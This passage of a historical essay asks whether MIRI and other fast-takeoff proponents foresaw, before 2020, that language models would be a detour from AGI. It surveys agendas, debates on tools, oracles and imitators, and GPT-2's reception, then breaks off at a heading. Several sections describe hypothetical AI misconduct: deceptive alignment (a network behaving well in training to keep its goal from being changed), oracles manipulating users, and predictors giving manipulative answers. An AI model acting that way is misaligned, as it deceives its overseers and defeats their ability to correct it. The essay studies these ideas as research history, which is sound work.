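This is hard to reconcile with a confident version of claim 2, that AGI will come from a different kind of system, but it is consistent with a tentative one. In *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, MIRI called itself relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without new paradigms "more theoretically principled than present-day machine learning techniques". In context, that phrase is about safety, not about whether machine learning could lead to AGI. MIRI worried that an AGI built with present-day techniques would be hard to align, which is a concern only if someone might build one.

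*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the agenda that Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues published in 2016, describes something very like a chatbot. Taylor and colleagues thought that nobody could write down a complete and safe goal for a powerful AI by hand. One alternative was to have the AI do what a trusted human would do if given time to think. They therefore imagined a system with a large collection of questions and one person's answers, all in ordinary language. The system would have to answer a new question the way that person would.

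Engineers now train language models on data of this form by adjusting the model to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, one word (or piece of a word) at a time:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*¹ | *x*) × P(*y*² | *x*, *y*¹) × P(*y*³ | *x*, *y*¹, *y*²) × …

where *y*¹, *y*² and so on are the successive words of the answer. Taylor and colleagues discussed other methods. They considered setting a second network to tell the machine's answers from the human's, and noted that if this judge understood grammar but not content, the imitator would learn only to be grammatical. They also thought variational autoencoders, which learn a compressed description of their data, particularly promising. They did not discuss plain word-by-word prediction, which researchers in machine translation were already using.

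Taylor and colleagues then raised a doubt that bears directly on claim 3, that language models would become widely capable before AGI. They wrote that it was "not yet clear" whether imitation could scale to hard tasks, such as designing a new type of jet engine or answering a topologist's questions. To imitate an engineer, a system might need a detailed psychological model of that engineer, and learning that model could be much harder than learning engineering itself. Someone who accepted this argument would expect machines trained directly on hard tasks to outpace machines that imitate experts.

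They hedged each step and called for more research, so this isn't a forecast, though it would have been a useful one. Yudkowsky was one of four authors, and they credited Christiano, his gradualist opponent, with a strong influence on this part, so we can't tell from the passage what any one of them expected. The passage also presents imitating human answers as a possible route to safe and powerful AI, not as a detour.

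Another example comes closer to anticipating GPT-3. Taylor and colleagues imagined a system that learns from human novels and writes new ones, even though it is by many measures quite a bit less intelligent than a person. They wanted to show that a human judge might fail to notice plagiarism. So they could imagine a machine that wrote at length without general intelligence, but they did not predict that anyone would build one soon or that it would keep improving.

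*2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* judged that MIRI's turn towards machine learning had been smaller in practice than the announcement suggested, because most of MIRI's published work was still on the theory of agents.

### Shorter timelines and gradient descent

By April 2017 MIRI's senior staff thought AGI was likely to come sooner than they had believed. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) lists AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had recently beaten the best human Go players, as one reason. The staff were impressed that it had met "surprisingly few obstacles" using known techniques and a great deal of computing power, without a new idea. They now expected AI to need fewer conceptual breakthroughs to rival people in other fields, and gave more weight to futures in which AGI shares features with the machine learning of the time.

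This is the strongest evidence in the plans against the idea that MIRI had always considered deep learning a dead end. It is also a change from 2011, when Yudkowsky guessed that AI needed about ten more big insights. But the change was moderate. The staff disagreed, and as a group they still gave medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035.

Their evidence included no progress in language. Two months earlier, MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) had passed on an argument by the data scientist Sarah Constantin that deep learning had broken with earlier trends in image and speech recognition but not in strategy games or language processing. The April update treats progress in Go as a surprise and does not discuss language. Its numerical forecasts are about MIRI's own progress. Soares scored each area of research from 1 to 5, and in 2016 he had predicted a 1 for one area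 that earned a 4. The update has no similar forecasts of what machine learning would and would not do by 2020, which would have settled much of the present argument.

In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) wrote that many of his colleagues were somewhat alarmed by how fast machine learning was advancing. He pointed out that evolution had produced human intelligence without understanding it, and that people might likewise reach AGI "via huge amounts of gradient descent", the method of repeated small corrections used to train neural networks. He warned of an inner optimizer whose goals differed from the ones its makers had trained it to achieve. In a footnote, he allowed that the easiest path to AGI might run through descendants of then-current deep learning.

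By then MIRI was looking for new foundations to replace gradient descent. Soares wanted methods that people could understand and align. He did not expect them to beat ordinary machine learning, and he wrote that they were not going to sort pictures of cats from other pictures "anytime soon". In hindsight, this search too could be mistaken for a bet that existing methods would fail.

Soares described a distinction that one can apply to language models, though he did not mention text prediction. He thought there was no need to worry about Deep Blue or AlphaGo taking over the world, even on implausibly large computers, because they reason only about a board. In his view, some dangers begin when a system reasons about the real world, perhaps by building "little representations of the whole of reality". He admitted that he could not say exactly why a hunter-gatherer's beliefs about a forest full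 of spirits count as such a representation when a chessboard does not. A network trained on writing about every subject seems closer to the hunter-gatherer, so anyone who had applied his distinction to language models in 2018 would have had some reason to take them seriously.

### What MIRI stopped publishing

In the same post, Soares announced that most of MIRI's future research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a particular benefit to safety. MIRI had already begun keeping its exploratory work private in 2017.

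Soares's main worry was that a better understanding of how to align AI might also help people build it. He thought it would be harmless to publish a discovery like interval arithmetic, which tracks the rounding error in a calculation without making it any faster. Publishing a discovery like probability theory might not be, because although probability theory cannot recognise a cat by itself, it guided the people who developed machine learning. Soares did not think MIRI could tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make. He also reported that researchers thought more freely in private, because they no longer shied away from ideas that might prove dangerous, and he doubted that outsiders would gain much from early, half-confused work. He accepted that keeping research private would make it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and show donors what they were paying for.

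OpenAI announced GPT-2 less than three months later, so the policy was in force when MIRI researchers would have had most reason to write about language models. It formally applied to research results, not to opinions about other people's research. But Soares also wrote that explaining MIRI's thinking was no longer a priority, and a researcher worried about speeding up AI might hesitate to call an approach a dead end, since that could help others avoid wasting time on it.

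MIRI's silence after 2018 is therefore weaker evidence of a lack of foresight than silence from a group that published freely. It cannot count in MIRI's favour either. If a researcher did write an accurate forecast about text predictors in an internal memo, outsiders cannot check its date or wording, or find out how many other internal forecasts were wrong.

### Winograd schemas and the fire alarm

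MIRI's members still commented on other people's results in public. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that no event before AGI would persuade everyone that it was near. MIRI referred readers to this essay and to the April update for its new views in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), so the essay is evidence of MIRI's views as well as Yudkowsky's.

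In it he recalled a conference at which a panel of famous AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, someone suggested a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another panellist suggested Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. In a standard example, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the program must say which one "it" is. Guessing gives about 50%. Programs were then scoring 50 to 60%, and the panellist felt sure that no technique would reach 80 or 90% in the next two years.

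Within months a paper reported about 70%. Yudkowsky granted that this had not yet proved the panellist wrong, though the prediction had a year left to run. He cared more about the experts' silence, which he took as a sign that they had no working model of progress to support their estimates of decades. He concluded that it is hard to predict what AI will be unable to do in two years, and "laughably hard" to predict it for ten.

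This was a test of language understanding, but Yudkowsky did not use the unexpected progress on it to say where he thought such programs were heading. His argument would also have made it hard for him to be confident in claim 1, that language models will stop short of AGI, because that is a claim about what a fast-moving technology will never do. He did make one such claim, writing that AlphaGo's method "obviously" does not scale to AGI. But in the same passage he raised his opinion of deep learning, because AlphaGo had persuaded him that the learning abilities of the human cortex were easier to match with "a ton of gradient descent and a zillion GPUs" (graphics chips) than he had thought.

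Defenders of the detour reply could also use another argument in the essay. People do not know in advance which impressive tasks are easier than they look, so the first ones that machines manage will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned less about progress towards AGI than about chess. The same could be true of fluent writing. This argument, published before GPT-2, is a general reason for caution about early successes, and it gives some support to claim 4, that gradual progress in language models would not be evidence about takeoff. However, Yudkowsky did not apply it to every success. He judged that AlphaGo, unlike Deep Blue, did reflect fairly general techniques. Anyone who wants to discount GPT-3 on these grounds has to show that it resembles Deep Blue more than AlphaGo, which is difficult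 given the range of tasks it can do.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky listed the conditions under which leading researchers, judging by their articles, would believe that AGI was imminent. One was that their own AI should impress them in ways that still felt magical. He explained this as "the AI seeming pretty smart in interaction and conversation", and that in turn as the AI "actually being an AGI already". A reader later asked in the comments whether ChatGPT, which did seem pretty smart in conversation, was therefore an AGI, or whether the impression was wrong.

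Yudkowsky was mocking other people's standards, so his wording may not be a considered forecast. Taken literally, though, it means that AGI will already have arrived by the time a machine converses impressively. Claim 3 requires a long period in which machines converse impressively but AGI has not arrived. Someone who expected such a period would probably have worded the joke differently.

### AlphaGo Zero

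A week after the fire alarm essay, MIRI posted Yudkowsky (2017), *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. DeepMind had trained the original AlphaGo partly on expert games. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself, and was better than any human after three days. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side of the old debate with Hanson. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to hold back sudden gains, but DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and the program had improved. Yudkowsky recalled having said, "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap," and thought he had been proved right. He added that a single laboratory had pulled ahead with a simpler design, when Hanson had expected progress to need many components from many companies.

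Hanson replied that computer science had long offered simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting lines to data, but that all of those tools together had not come close to AGI. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but doubted that it was the last one needed or even close to the last.

In 2017, Hanson argued that an impressive program of limited scope reveals little about AGI. Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", but argued that it was still relevant. He wrote that people could learn about the speed of progress before any AI improved itself, and about the importance of algorithms before any AI had "the general intelligence trick". He thought that if AGI was going to develop slowly and depend on a large industry, the AI of 2017 should have looked different.

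That reasoning creates a problem for claim 4. If progress in AlphaGo Zero, which is not AGI, can be evidence for fast takeoff, then progress in other systems that are not AGI can be evidence against it. Language models fit Hanson's picture better than AlphaGo Zero did, because they depend on a vast amount of human knowledge and a large industry improves them step by step.

A defender can answer that AlphaGo Zero is more informative than a language model. It learned by trying to win and discovered moves that no human had taught it, as a dangerous agent would have to do in the wider world, while a language model learns what people have already written. This distinction is reasonable, but Yudkowsky did not draw it in the article. He treated learning without human data as support for his theory and did not discuss what learning from human data would mean for it.

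An event can also support a view more strongly than its absence would count against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fast-takeoff view had given a result like AlphaGo Zero a 20% chance by 2017 and Hanson's view had given it 5%. Seeing the result multiplies the odds in favour of fast takeoff by four. Not seeing it would have multiplied them by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, which is only a small reduction. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress, so he could consistently have treated its absence as weak evidence against his view. But language models are a further event, beyond the absence of another AlphaGo Zero. How much they count against him depends on how likely he thought they were, and he had given no estimate.

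The article does not clearly imply that learning from human text would fail. Yudkowsky had more or less argued since 2008 that human knowledge is worthless beside a good algorithm, which would suggest that training a machine on billions of human sentences is a waste of time. But he acknowledged that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own experience. He then considered a reply Hanson might make, that the real world contains many facts that take centuries to gather and that an AI could not absorb quickly. Yudkowsky found this implausible, since people learn such facts from one another. He called it a "world-wrecking assumption", because the world ends if someone relies on it and it is false.

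So he expected that an AI could learn quickly from humans, but doubted that it would have to depend on them. GPT-3 fits his expectation at least as well as it fits Hanson's. The article does not meet the test for an advance prediction about text, because neither the success nor the failure of language models would have contradicted it.

None of MIRI's agendas, updates or comments from 2014 to 2018 meets that test for any of the four claims, but some of them lean one way or the other:

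| Document | 1. Language models stop short of AGI | 2. AGI comes from a different kind of system | 3. Language models become widely capable first | 4. Their gradual progress says nothing about takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | Silent | Concerned with agents, but leaves their design open | Silent | Silent |
| Taylor and colleagues, 2016 | Doubts that imitation scales to hard tasks | Plans for AGI that resembles present machine learning | Leans against for hard tasks; imagines a fluent novelist | Silent |
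| MIRI, April 2017 | Silent | Leans against | Silent | Silent |
| Yudkowsky on the fire alarm, 2017 | Silent on text; rejects AlphaGo's method | Unsure how many insights are missing | Leans against, in an aside | Some support, from the argument about easy tasks |
| Yudkowsky on AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Silent | Thinks AlphaGo lacks something that makes humans general | Silent | Leans against |
| Soares, 2018 | Silent | Leaves gradient descent open as a route | Silent | Silent |

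## Arguments before 2020 about predictors, tools and imitators

MIRI's research plans barely covered what a machine trained on human text might become. Fast-takeoff proponents said more about the wider class of machines that would only make predictions, answer questions or copy people. Others repeatedly suggested these machines as a safe substitute for agents, and the proponents explained why they were not convinced. Those explanations are the most likely place to find an early statement of the detour reply, if there is one.

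Someone who doubts that such machines are a safe substitute might be making any of three arguments. The *ceiling argument* is that a machine that copies people cannot reach general ability. This supports claim 1, that language models will stop short of AGI. The *overtaking argument* is that such a machine might become very capable, but agents would overtake it. This comes nearest to claim 4, because if agents advance separately, gradual progress in imitators is little evidence of how fast agents will improve. The *hidden-agent argument* is that a good enough imitator would contain an agent. This contradicts the detour reply, because it implies that language models are one route to the machines that fast takeoff is about.

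### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reposts his complaint that the institute neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide. An agent would work out the best action and then take it. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate these two steps and leave out the second. He believed a tool with general intelligence was possible and "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

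He also sketched the program. It would go through every possible plan *a*, use its data *D* to predict the outcome *f*(*a*, *D*), score that outcome with a function *U* that captures what the user wants, and report the plan with the highest

*U*(*f*(*a*, *D*))

Yudkowsky replied that no program could check every plan, so the answer would depend on how it searched. To find plans better than any human's, it would have to invent new methods. Mathematicians and programmers took thirty years to find a way to solve any Rubik's Cube position in at most twenty moves. A tool that improved on their work would have to do original computer science and write its own code. People could not check many of its answers, and a tool built to favour plans that users found convincing might select plans that misled them. Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would take much the same expertise as building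 a safe agent.

This is closest to the hidden-agent argument, because the tool would need most of what makes an agent dangerous. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely, "but not impossible", that people could build a smarter-than-human tool that did not improve itself. He did not say that a tool would fall short of general intelligence.

One passage does sound like the ceiling argument. Karnofsky had imagined taking the brain's method of prediction and running it on better hardware. Yudkowsky doubted that the brain had one simple predictive algorithm that anyone could copy and run with more computing power to get better plans. He wrote that people solved Rubik's Cube in twenty moves by studying its structure and then writing a program that worked differently from their natural planning ability. But those people succeeded, so a machine that could copy everything they did, including the research, would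 succeed too.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software acts without asking permission. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders, because consulting a human is usually more trouble than it is worth. He used this to explain why tool AI had not seemed an obvious proposal. The same point could begin an argument that agents would overtake tools, but he did not predict that agents would arrive first.

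Karnofsky's tool compares plans by their predicted results and lacks only the final step of acting. GPT-3 learned to continue text and had no explicit step for comparing the results of plans, so a language model like it is not a tool in Karnofsky's sense. An argument that his tool would be nearly an agent therefore does not show that a text predictor would be.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed tools again in *Superintelligence* (2014), along with oracles, which only answer questions. According to the summary in Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Bostrom warned that an oracle might steer its users toward easy questions, or change the world to make it simpler to predict. He thought that a tool would start to find dangerous "creative" plans once it was capable enough. A tool might therefore seem harmless for years and then become dangerous, so a run of safe tools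 would not be very reassuring. The danger would still come from the tools themselves rather than from another kind of machine.

### Why agents might overtake tools

Branwen first published his essay in 2016. He has since revised it, and it now mentions GPT-3, so the current wording is poor evidence of what he thought before 2020, though the title makes his thesis clear enough. He gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools.

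One argument is economic. Competitors who remove the human from decisions will tend to beat those who do not, because the human slows the process and can make mistakes. If a person who approves each decision accounts for a share *h* of the time it takes, the whole process can run at most 1/*h* times as fast, even if the machine's part becomes instantaneous. At a trading firm where the human takes half the time, better software can at most double the speed. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, the human at first chose most of the moves and later did little but prepare openings, and by about 2007 human mistakes were deciding games.

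The other reason is that acting helps a machine learn. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. Branwen offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools: an agent can act when that helps and otherwise do what a tool would do. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when not to act. But the proof applies to the best possible agent and tool, and engineers may find it much easier to build a good tool first.

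*Tools want to become agents* argues more briefly for a similar conclusion. If someone asks a tool for the most effective plan that uses their available resources, those resources include the tool itself, which may be far cleverer than anyone else involved. The best plan could therefore be to let the tool act.

Among the arguments about tools, Branwen's comes closest to supporting claim 4, but it does not show that agents progress largely independently of predictors, as claim 4 requires. Branwen says that an agent benefits from being a better tool, because it has to understand its surroundings and its inputs. If engineers make agents by adding actions to good predictors, then how fast predictors improve is evidence of how fast agents will improve. A defender of the detour reply would have to argue that agents will soon learn in a way that depends little on the predictors they were built from,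 and Branwen does not argue this.

### Yudkowsky on imitating people

Language models are imitators, so arguments about imitation apply to them more directly than arguments about tools do. Imitation was a common way to train AI well before GPT-2. *How common is imitation?* (Christiano, 2016) called it "a dominant training paradigm", since translation programs copy human translators and image recognisers copy the people who label the images.

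Christiano wanted to use imitation to build powerful AI safely. In his proposal, called amplification, engineers train an AI to imitate a person. They then have many copies work together, train a new AI to imitate the whole team, and repeat. Ideally, the AI becomes more capable with each round and keeps the original person's good intentions.

Yudkowsky wrote up his objections in March 2018, and Christiano added replies. The critique covers a good deal more than imitation, but its central argument runs as follows:

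1. To imitate a person exactly, a machine needs all of the abilities that the person displays, and it must also reproduce their habits and mistakes.
2. Exact imitation is therefore harder than doing better than the person.
3. By the time anyone can build an exact imitator, someone will already be able to build a dangerous AGI, and the imitator will be one itself.
4. A less exact imitator could be a weaker machine, but it might lose the person's intelligence or good character.
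5. So amplification needs a level of exactness that makes the imitator strong enough to be useful and keeps it safe, and Yudkowsky doubted that there was one.

Yudkowsky illustrated the second step with Go. Building a program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku is easier than building one that plays so much like him that a scholar cannot tell the difference. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. He thought that a realistic AI that passed a strict version of the Turing test would probably have to be smarter than any human on Earth.

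The third step contains two of the three arguments about these machines. The first is the overtaking argument: Yudkowsky expected a possibly dangerous delay between the first AGI of any kind and the first one able to imitate people this well. The second is the hidden-agent argument: he thought that the imitator would be "an extremely dangerous unaligned superintelligence". Someone who believes the hidden-agent argument cannot also say that imitation won't lead to AGI.

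Yudkowsky came nearest to the ceiling argument when he discussed Christiano's team of simulated people, who each work for one day and then pass on their results. He asked how people who could learn no more than algebra in a day would ever invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method for training neural networks. He thought they could do it only by following the steps of some larger program that none of them understood. He was not sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90, each living for a day, would ever invent the wheel.

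Yudkowsky was questioning what a team of weak imitators could do, and especially whether the team would inherit its members' good intentions. He was not predicting how capable a single network would become if trained on more and more text. He also allowed that the team might succeed by running an AGI without understanding it, so he did not claim that imitation must stop short of general intelligence.

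Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said he didn't need it. He would accept imitators that "mess up all over the place", as long as they were not pursuing harmful goals. He also suggested settling part of the disagreement by experiment, and asked Yudkowsky to be more precise about which tasks would and would not work. Christiano thought inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. A list of tasks from Yudkowsky would have been the kind of advance prediction that is now missing, but in his critique he named only one bottleneck, which concerned Hessian-free optimization.

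Language models later became most relevant to the fourth step. Yudkowsky worried that imitation would remain "an enormous ask" until engineers made it much less exact, and that by then it might not be very intelligent. GPT-3 imitated no one in particular and made mistakes that no careful writer would make, but it shows that a very inexact imitator can still have surprisingly broad abilities. One later commentator quoted Yudkowsky's doubts about high-fidelity imitation and thought that progress in language modelling had made them look much weaker than in 2018.

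A defender can fairly answer that Yudkowsky wanted an imitation reliable enough to trust with the future of the world, which GPT-3 was not. But someone who confidently expected useful imitators to arrive early would have had reason to mention them here, because they would have helped Christiano's case. Yudkowsky mostly considers imitators that are either too weak for the job or already superintelligent, while Claim 3, that language models will become widely capable step by step before AGI, is about the ones in between.

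The critique even describes a text predictor. Yudkowsky considered training a large number of superintelligent AIs to predict the messages that people would send one another, and rejecting any that predicted badly. He supposed that a dishonest predictor took one millionth of the probability from the genuine messages and gave it to harmful ones. Each genuine message would then multiply the odds in that predictor's favour by only 1 − 10⁻⁶. After *n* messages the odds would have fallen by a factor of

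(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*n*/1,000,000)

A million messages would reduce them to about 37% of their starting value, and seven million would reduce them roughly a thousandfold. In his example, each message took a person a day to produce. Christiano guessed that a cleverer scheme would need only a small, fixed number of samples for each bad predictor.

Two years before GPT-3, Yudkowsky discussed a machine with the same task as a language model and worried that it would be a superintelligence with plans of its own. He did not say that such a machine was likely, or that simply scaling up a text predictor would produce one. But he objected that the extreme case would be too dangerous, not that it would be irrelevant to AGI.

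He was also enthusiastic about imitation. A machine that imitated a good person exactly would avoid many of the dangers of training by reward, and he wrote that this insight "may prove vital at some point". He recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

In another online discussion, in 2019, one participant made a clearer version of the overtaking argument. Much as Taylor and colleagues had in 2016, the participant argued that an imitator has to model people in detail, quirks included, while an agent can model only what matters for its goal. This seemed consistent with the fact that reward-trained agents had reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitators had. A dangerous agent might therefore be built well before an imitator that was safe and capable enough to help. An opponent replied that an imitator needs to model people only in the situations they will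 face, whereas an agent must also consider situations that it will decide to avoid.

The video games are good evidence for the first participant, but GPT-3, an imitator, could write competently on many subjects before any agent trained from scratch by reward could. This does not refute the argument, which concerned imitators accurate enough to be trusted. But anyone convinced by it would have had little reason to expect imitators to take the lead in so many fields.

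### The agent inside the imitator

The most direct statement of the hidden-agent argument is in *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on Arbital, a reference website that Yudkowsky helped to found. The article discusses proposals to make AI safe by removing consequentialist reasoning, such as building imitators. It objects that an AI that imitates a human consequentialist "must be representing consequentialism inside itself somewhere".

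The argument starts from the fact that people often choose actions by predicting their consequences, as when someone goes to the airport to get to Oxford. A machine that reproduces such behaviour in new situations has to make the same choices, and the obvious way to do that is to predict the consequences too. So a machine can still plan even if it wasn't trained to pursue a goal.

The weak point in this argument is the step from representing a plan to having one. A novelist can work out what a murderer would do next without wanting anyone dead. Similarly, a machine could contain an accurate model of human planning and use it only to choose the next word. Arbital's wording leaves open whether such a machine would count as an agent. But it does rule out the view that imitators have nothing to do with consequentialist reasoning, and the detour reply often relies on something close to that view.

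The page also raises the possibility that a machine may have to choose its own thoughts by their consequences to be clever enough to be useful. An earlier version in LessWrong's revision history mentions "enormous recurrent neural networks" that gradient descent pushes until they contain consequentialist reasoning. Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time, and researchers widely used them for language before the transformer. The earlier version does not mention text, but it plainly allows that ordinary training of a very large network could produce a consequentialist.

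Arbital's *Optimization daemons* describes how optimization can produce a new optimizer with its own goals. Natural selection optimized DNA for reproduction and eventually produced humans, who pursue goals of their own and use birth control. "Daemon" is an early name for this kind of inner optimizer. According to Arbital, the optimization pressure in all AI systems of the time seemed too weak to create a daemon, and a three-layer network without loops would probably never contain one, even with nearly a trillion neurons.

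Neither page gives an author or a date, so they cannot fully meet the test for an advance prediction, though LessWrong's *mesa optimization* dates the page on daemons to "probably" 2016. A third page, Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, treats teaching a machine to answer questions in human-like text as an unsolved technical problem. One of its options is to score the machine by the probability it gives to the person's real answer. The page says that nobody could guarantee this method would be efficient, even where imitating the person was efficient, but it doesn't say that the method would fail.

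Proponents could also defend fast takeoff by appealing to daemons. In Arbital's account of human evolution, capability rose very quickly once brains started to share what they had learned. If a daemon appeared in a language model, there might likewise be years of smooth progress and then a sudden jump. That would support part of claim 4, since the smooth progress would be little help in predicting the jump. But because the jump would happen in a language model, a proponent who uses this argument has to give up the claim that language models are a detour.

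In June 2019, Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, including Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, turned this idea into a detailed theory in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They called the inner optimizer a "mesa-optimizer". Training rewards a network for good results, and a network that contains a general search method may get good results on many tasks. Its internal goal may differ from the one its makers intended. A clever enough network could even behave well during training to keep its makers from changing that goal, which Hubinger and his co-authors called deceptive alignment. Predicting human writing requires a model of humans, and they thought tasks that require such a model might make mesa-optimizers more likely, since humans are optimizers too.

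Arguments that imitators are dangerous go back further than most critics of the detour reply mention. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) trace six such arguments to their sources. The earliest is from Yudkowsky in 2008, and others are from Christiano in 2016 and from David Krueger and Hubinger's group in 2019. Cohen and Hutter think that all six fail. If they are right, the danger of imitators is a weaker objection to the detour reply than Yudkowsky's own arguments imply, but that would not show that he made the reply before 2020.

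Krueger defended his version in the 2019 discussion. He worried that an imitator would learn superhuman planning, which is probably simpler than planning with human limits. An opponent argued that the data would quickly rule this out, because real people do not behave like superhuman planners who take over the world. Krueger called this a very good argument and was still deciding how much of his concern it resolved. He also suggested that neural networks learn through a series of "aha" moments. A network might first discover planning in general and only later learn the human limits, and it would be dangerous in between.

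Not everyone who knew these ideas took them seriously or expected agents to emerge from text prediction. Branwen writes in his essay that the danger of planners arising inside a tool seemed "mostly theoretical" to him until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents. But people had already raised the possibility in print, and several of them were at MIRI or close to it.

### Text prediction as a route to AGI

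By August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Steven Byrnes was writing about text predictors as a possible form of AGI. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* he considered machines that learn by hiding part of their data and predicting it from the rest. Byrnes reasoned that better prediction requires deeper understanding. To predict a film of a falling rock, for example, a machine must have learned that the rock will stop when it reaches the ground. He also thought that this kind of learning provides most of human intelligence, and he saw GPT-2 as an example of how much it could achieve even from text alone.

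Byrnes thought such a machine could be safe if people used it only to answer questions. He reasoned that gradient descent makes the right answer more likely for data already chosen, but does not reward the machine for arranging to receive easier data later. He soon became less sure. On 20 August, he explained in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* that a predictor could begin to give manipulative answers if it interacts with people and includes those interactions in its model of the world.

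That October, Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, explored the same danger in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. A company builds a machine that is meant only to predict, and its staff gradually realise that a prediction can help cause what it predicts. They also worry that processes inside the machine might benefit from steering events. Demski did not present the story as a forecast, but it suggests that not everyone at MIRI thought predictors were irrelevant.

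One reader of Byrnes's first post came close to making claim 1. The reader imagined asking a future "GPT-3" trained on medical textbooks for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and predicted that "it will tell you what humans have said about curing Alzheimer's." Finding a new cure would require searching through many logical steps, which the reader thought a large text predictor would not do. Even if it somehow understood the cure, the reader argued, it would still give the most likely continuation of the text, not the true one. Byrnes answered that search would be an essential part of future systems of this kind. He added that a machine asked to fill in the missing result of an experiment would predict better by understanding biology better, even beyond human level.

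This is the most specific early version of the ceiling argument, and it could be tested against later events. But the reader conceded that a network might be able to give the cure directly, and didn't discuss takeoff speed or how useful the machine would be in the meantime. Another reader thought self-supervised learning was much *more* likely than reinforcement learning to produce AGI, and named daemons as the main risk.

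Byrnes's wording does not match claim 1, because he thought it "somewhat less likely, but not impossible" that people would get AGI by scaling the transformer "to some ridiculous size". He guessed that researchers would find architectures that worked more like the brain, and that AGI would follow "shortly thereafter". This is a tentative version of claim 2, that AGI will come from a different kind of system, if a different architecture counts as a different kind. But these systems would learn by prediction, as language models do, and he called AGI from such learning alone "a live possibility but far from certain". The detour reply distinguishes language models from agents mainly by how they learn, and Byrnes did not rule out either way of learning as a route to AGI.

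He has since become much more doubtful that language models will reach AGI, but nothing in his 2019 post suggests that he already had a reason to discount their progress. At the end of the post, he listed questions he could not yet answer, including how AGI built entirely by self-supervised learning would affect takeoff speed.

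## What was said about GPT-2 between February 2019 and May 2020

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, fast-takeoff proponents had their best opportunity before GPT-3 to say that language models would not lead to AGI. The public could now read whole pages written by a text predictor, and within days many people were arguing about where such programs were heading, in posts that still exist.

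### What GPT-2 could do

According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To get writing of reasonable quality, OpenAI used pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three points. It called the model a "direct scale-up" of its predecessor, with more than ten times the parameters and data.

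Surprisingly, GPT-2 could crudely translate, summarise and answer questions, although nobody had trained it to do these tasks. Its training text came from 8 million web pages, which contained many unintended examples of such tasks. For instance, where a page gives a French sentence followed by its English translation, learning to predict the second from the first teaches a program a little about translation. Specialised systems still did all of these tasks better.

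How large an advance this was depended on the measure. Researchers often score a language model by its perplexity, which for a text of *N* words is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln P(each word | the words before it))

On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, GPT-2 cut the record perplexity from 99 to 8.6. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. People score about 1 or 2. But the record accuracy rose only from 59% to 63%, compared with more than 95% for people. An observer could therefore read OpenAI's results on this test as either a large advance or a small one.

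GPT-2 also set a record of 70.7% on Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles from Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay. The previous record in OpenAI's comparison was 63.7%. Two years had now passed since the panellist forecast that no technique would reach 80% in that time, and the forecast seems to have held. Few forecasts about language understanding were specific and had a deadline, and this one came from someone who thought AGI was far off.

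GPT-2 repeated itself, changed the subject without reason and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. About half its samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical ones. OpenAI nevertheless expected its performance on language tasks to improve with more data and computation, and thought that systems like it could lead to writing assistants and "more capable dialogue agents". This is a mild form of claim 3, that language models would become widely capable step by step before AGI. OpenAI published this prediction fifteen months before GPT-3, without mentioning AGI.

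Much of the early argument about GPT-2 was about its release rather than AGI. OpenAI released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text. According to CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, this decision drew even more attention than the model's writing. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that the general reaction was amazement and concern, but that academics who worked on language were largely negative. Some of them said that the press should not cover GPT-2 because it was nothing special.

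### MIRI's response

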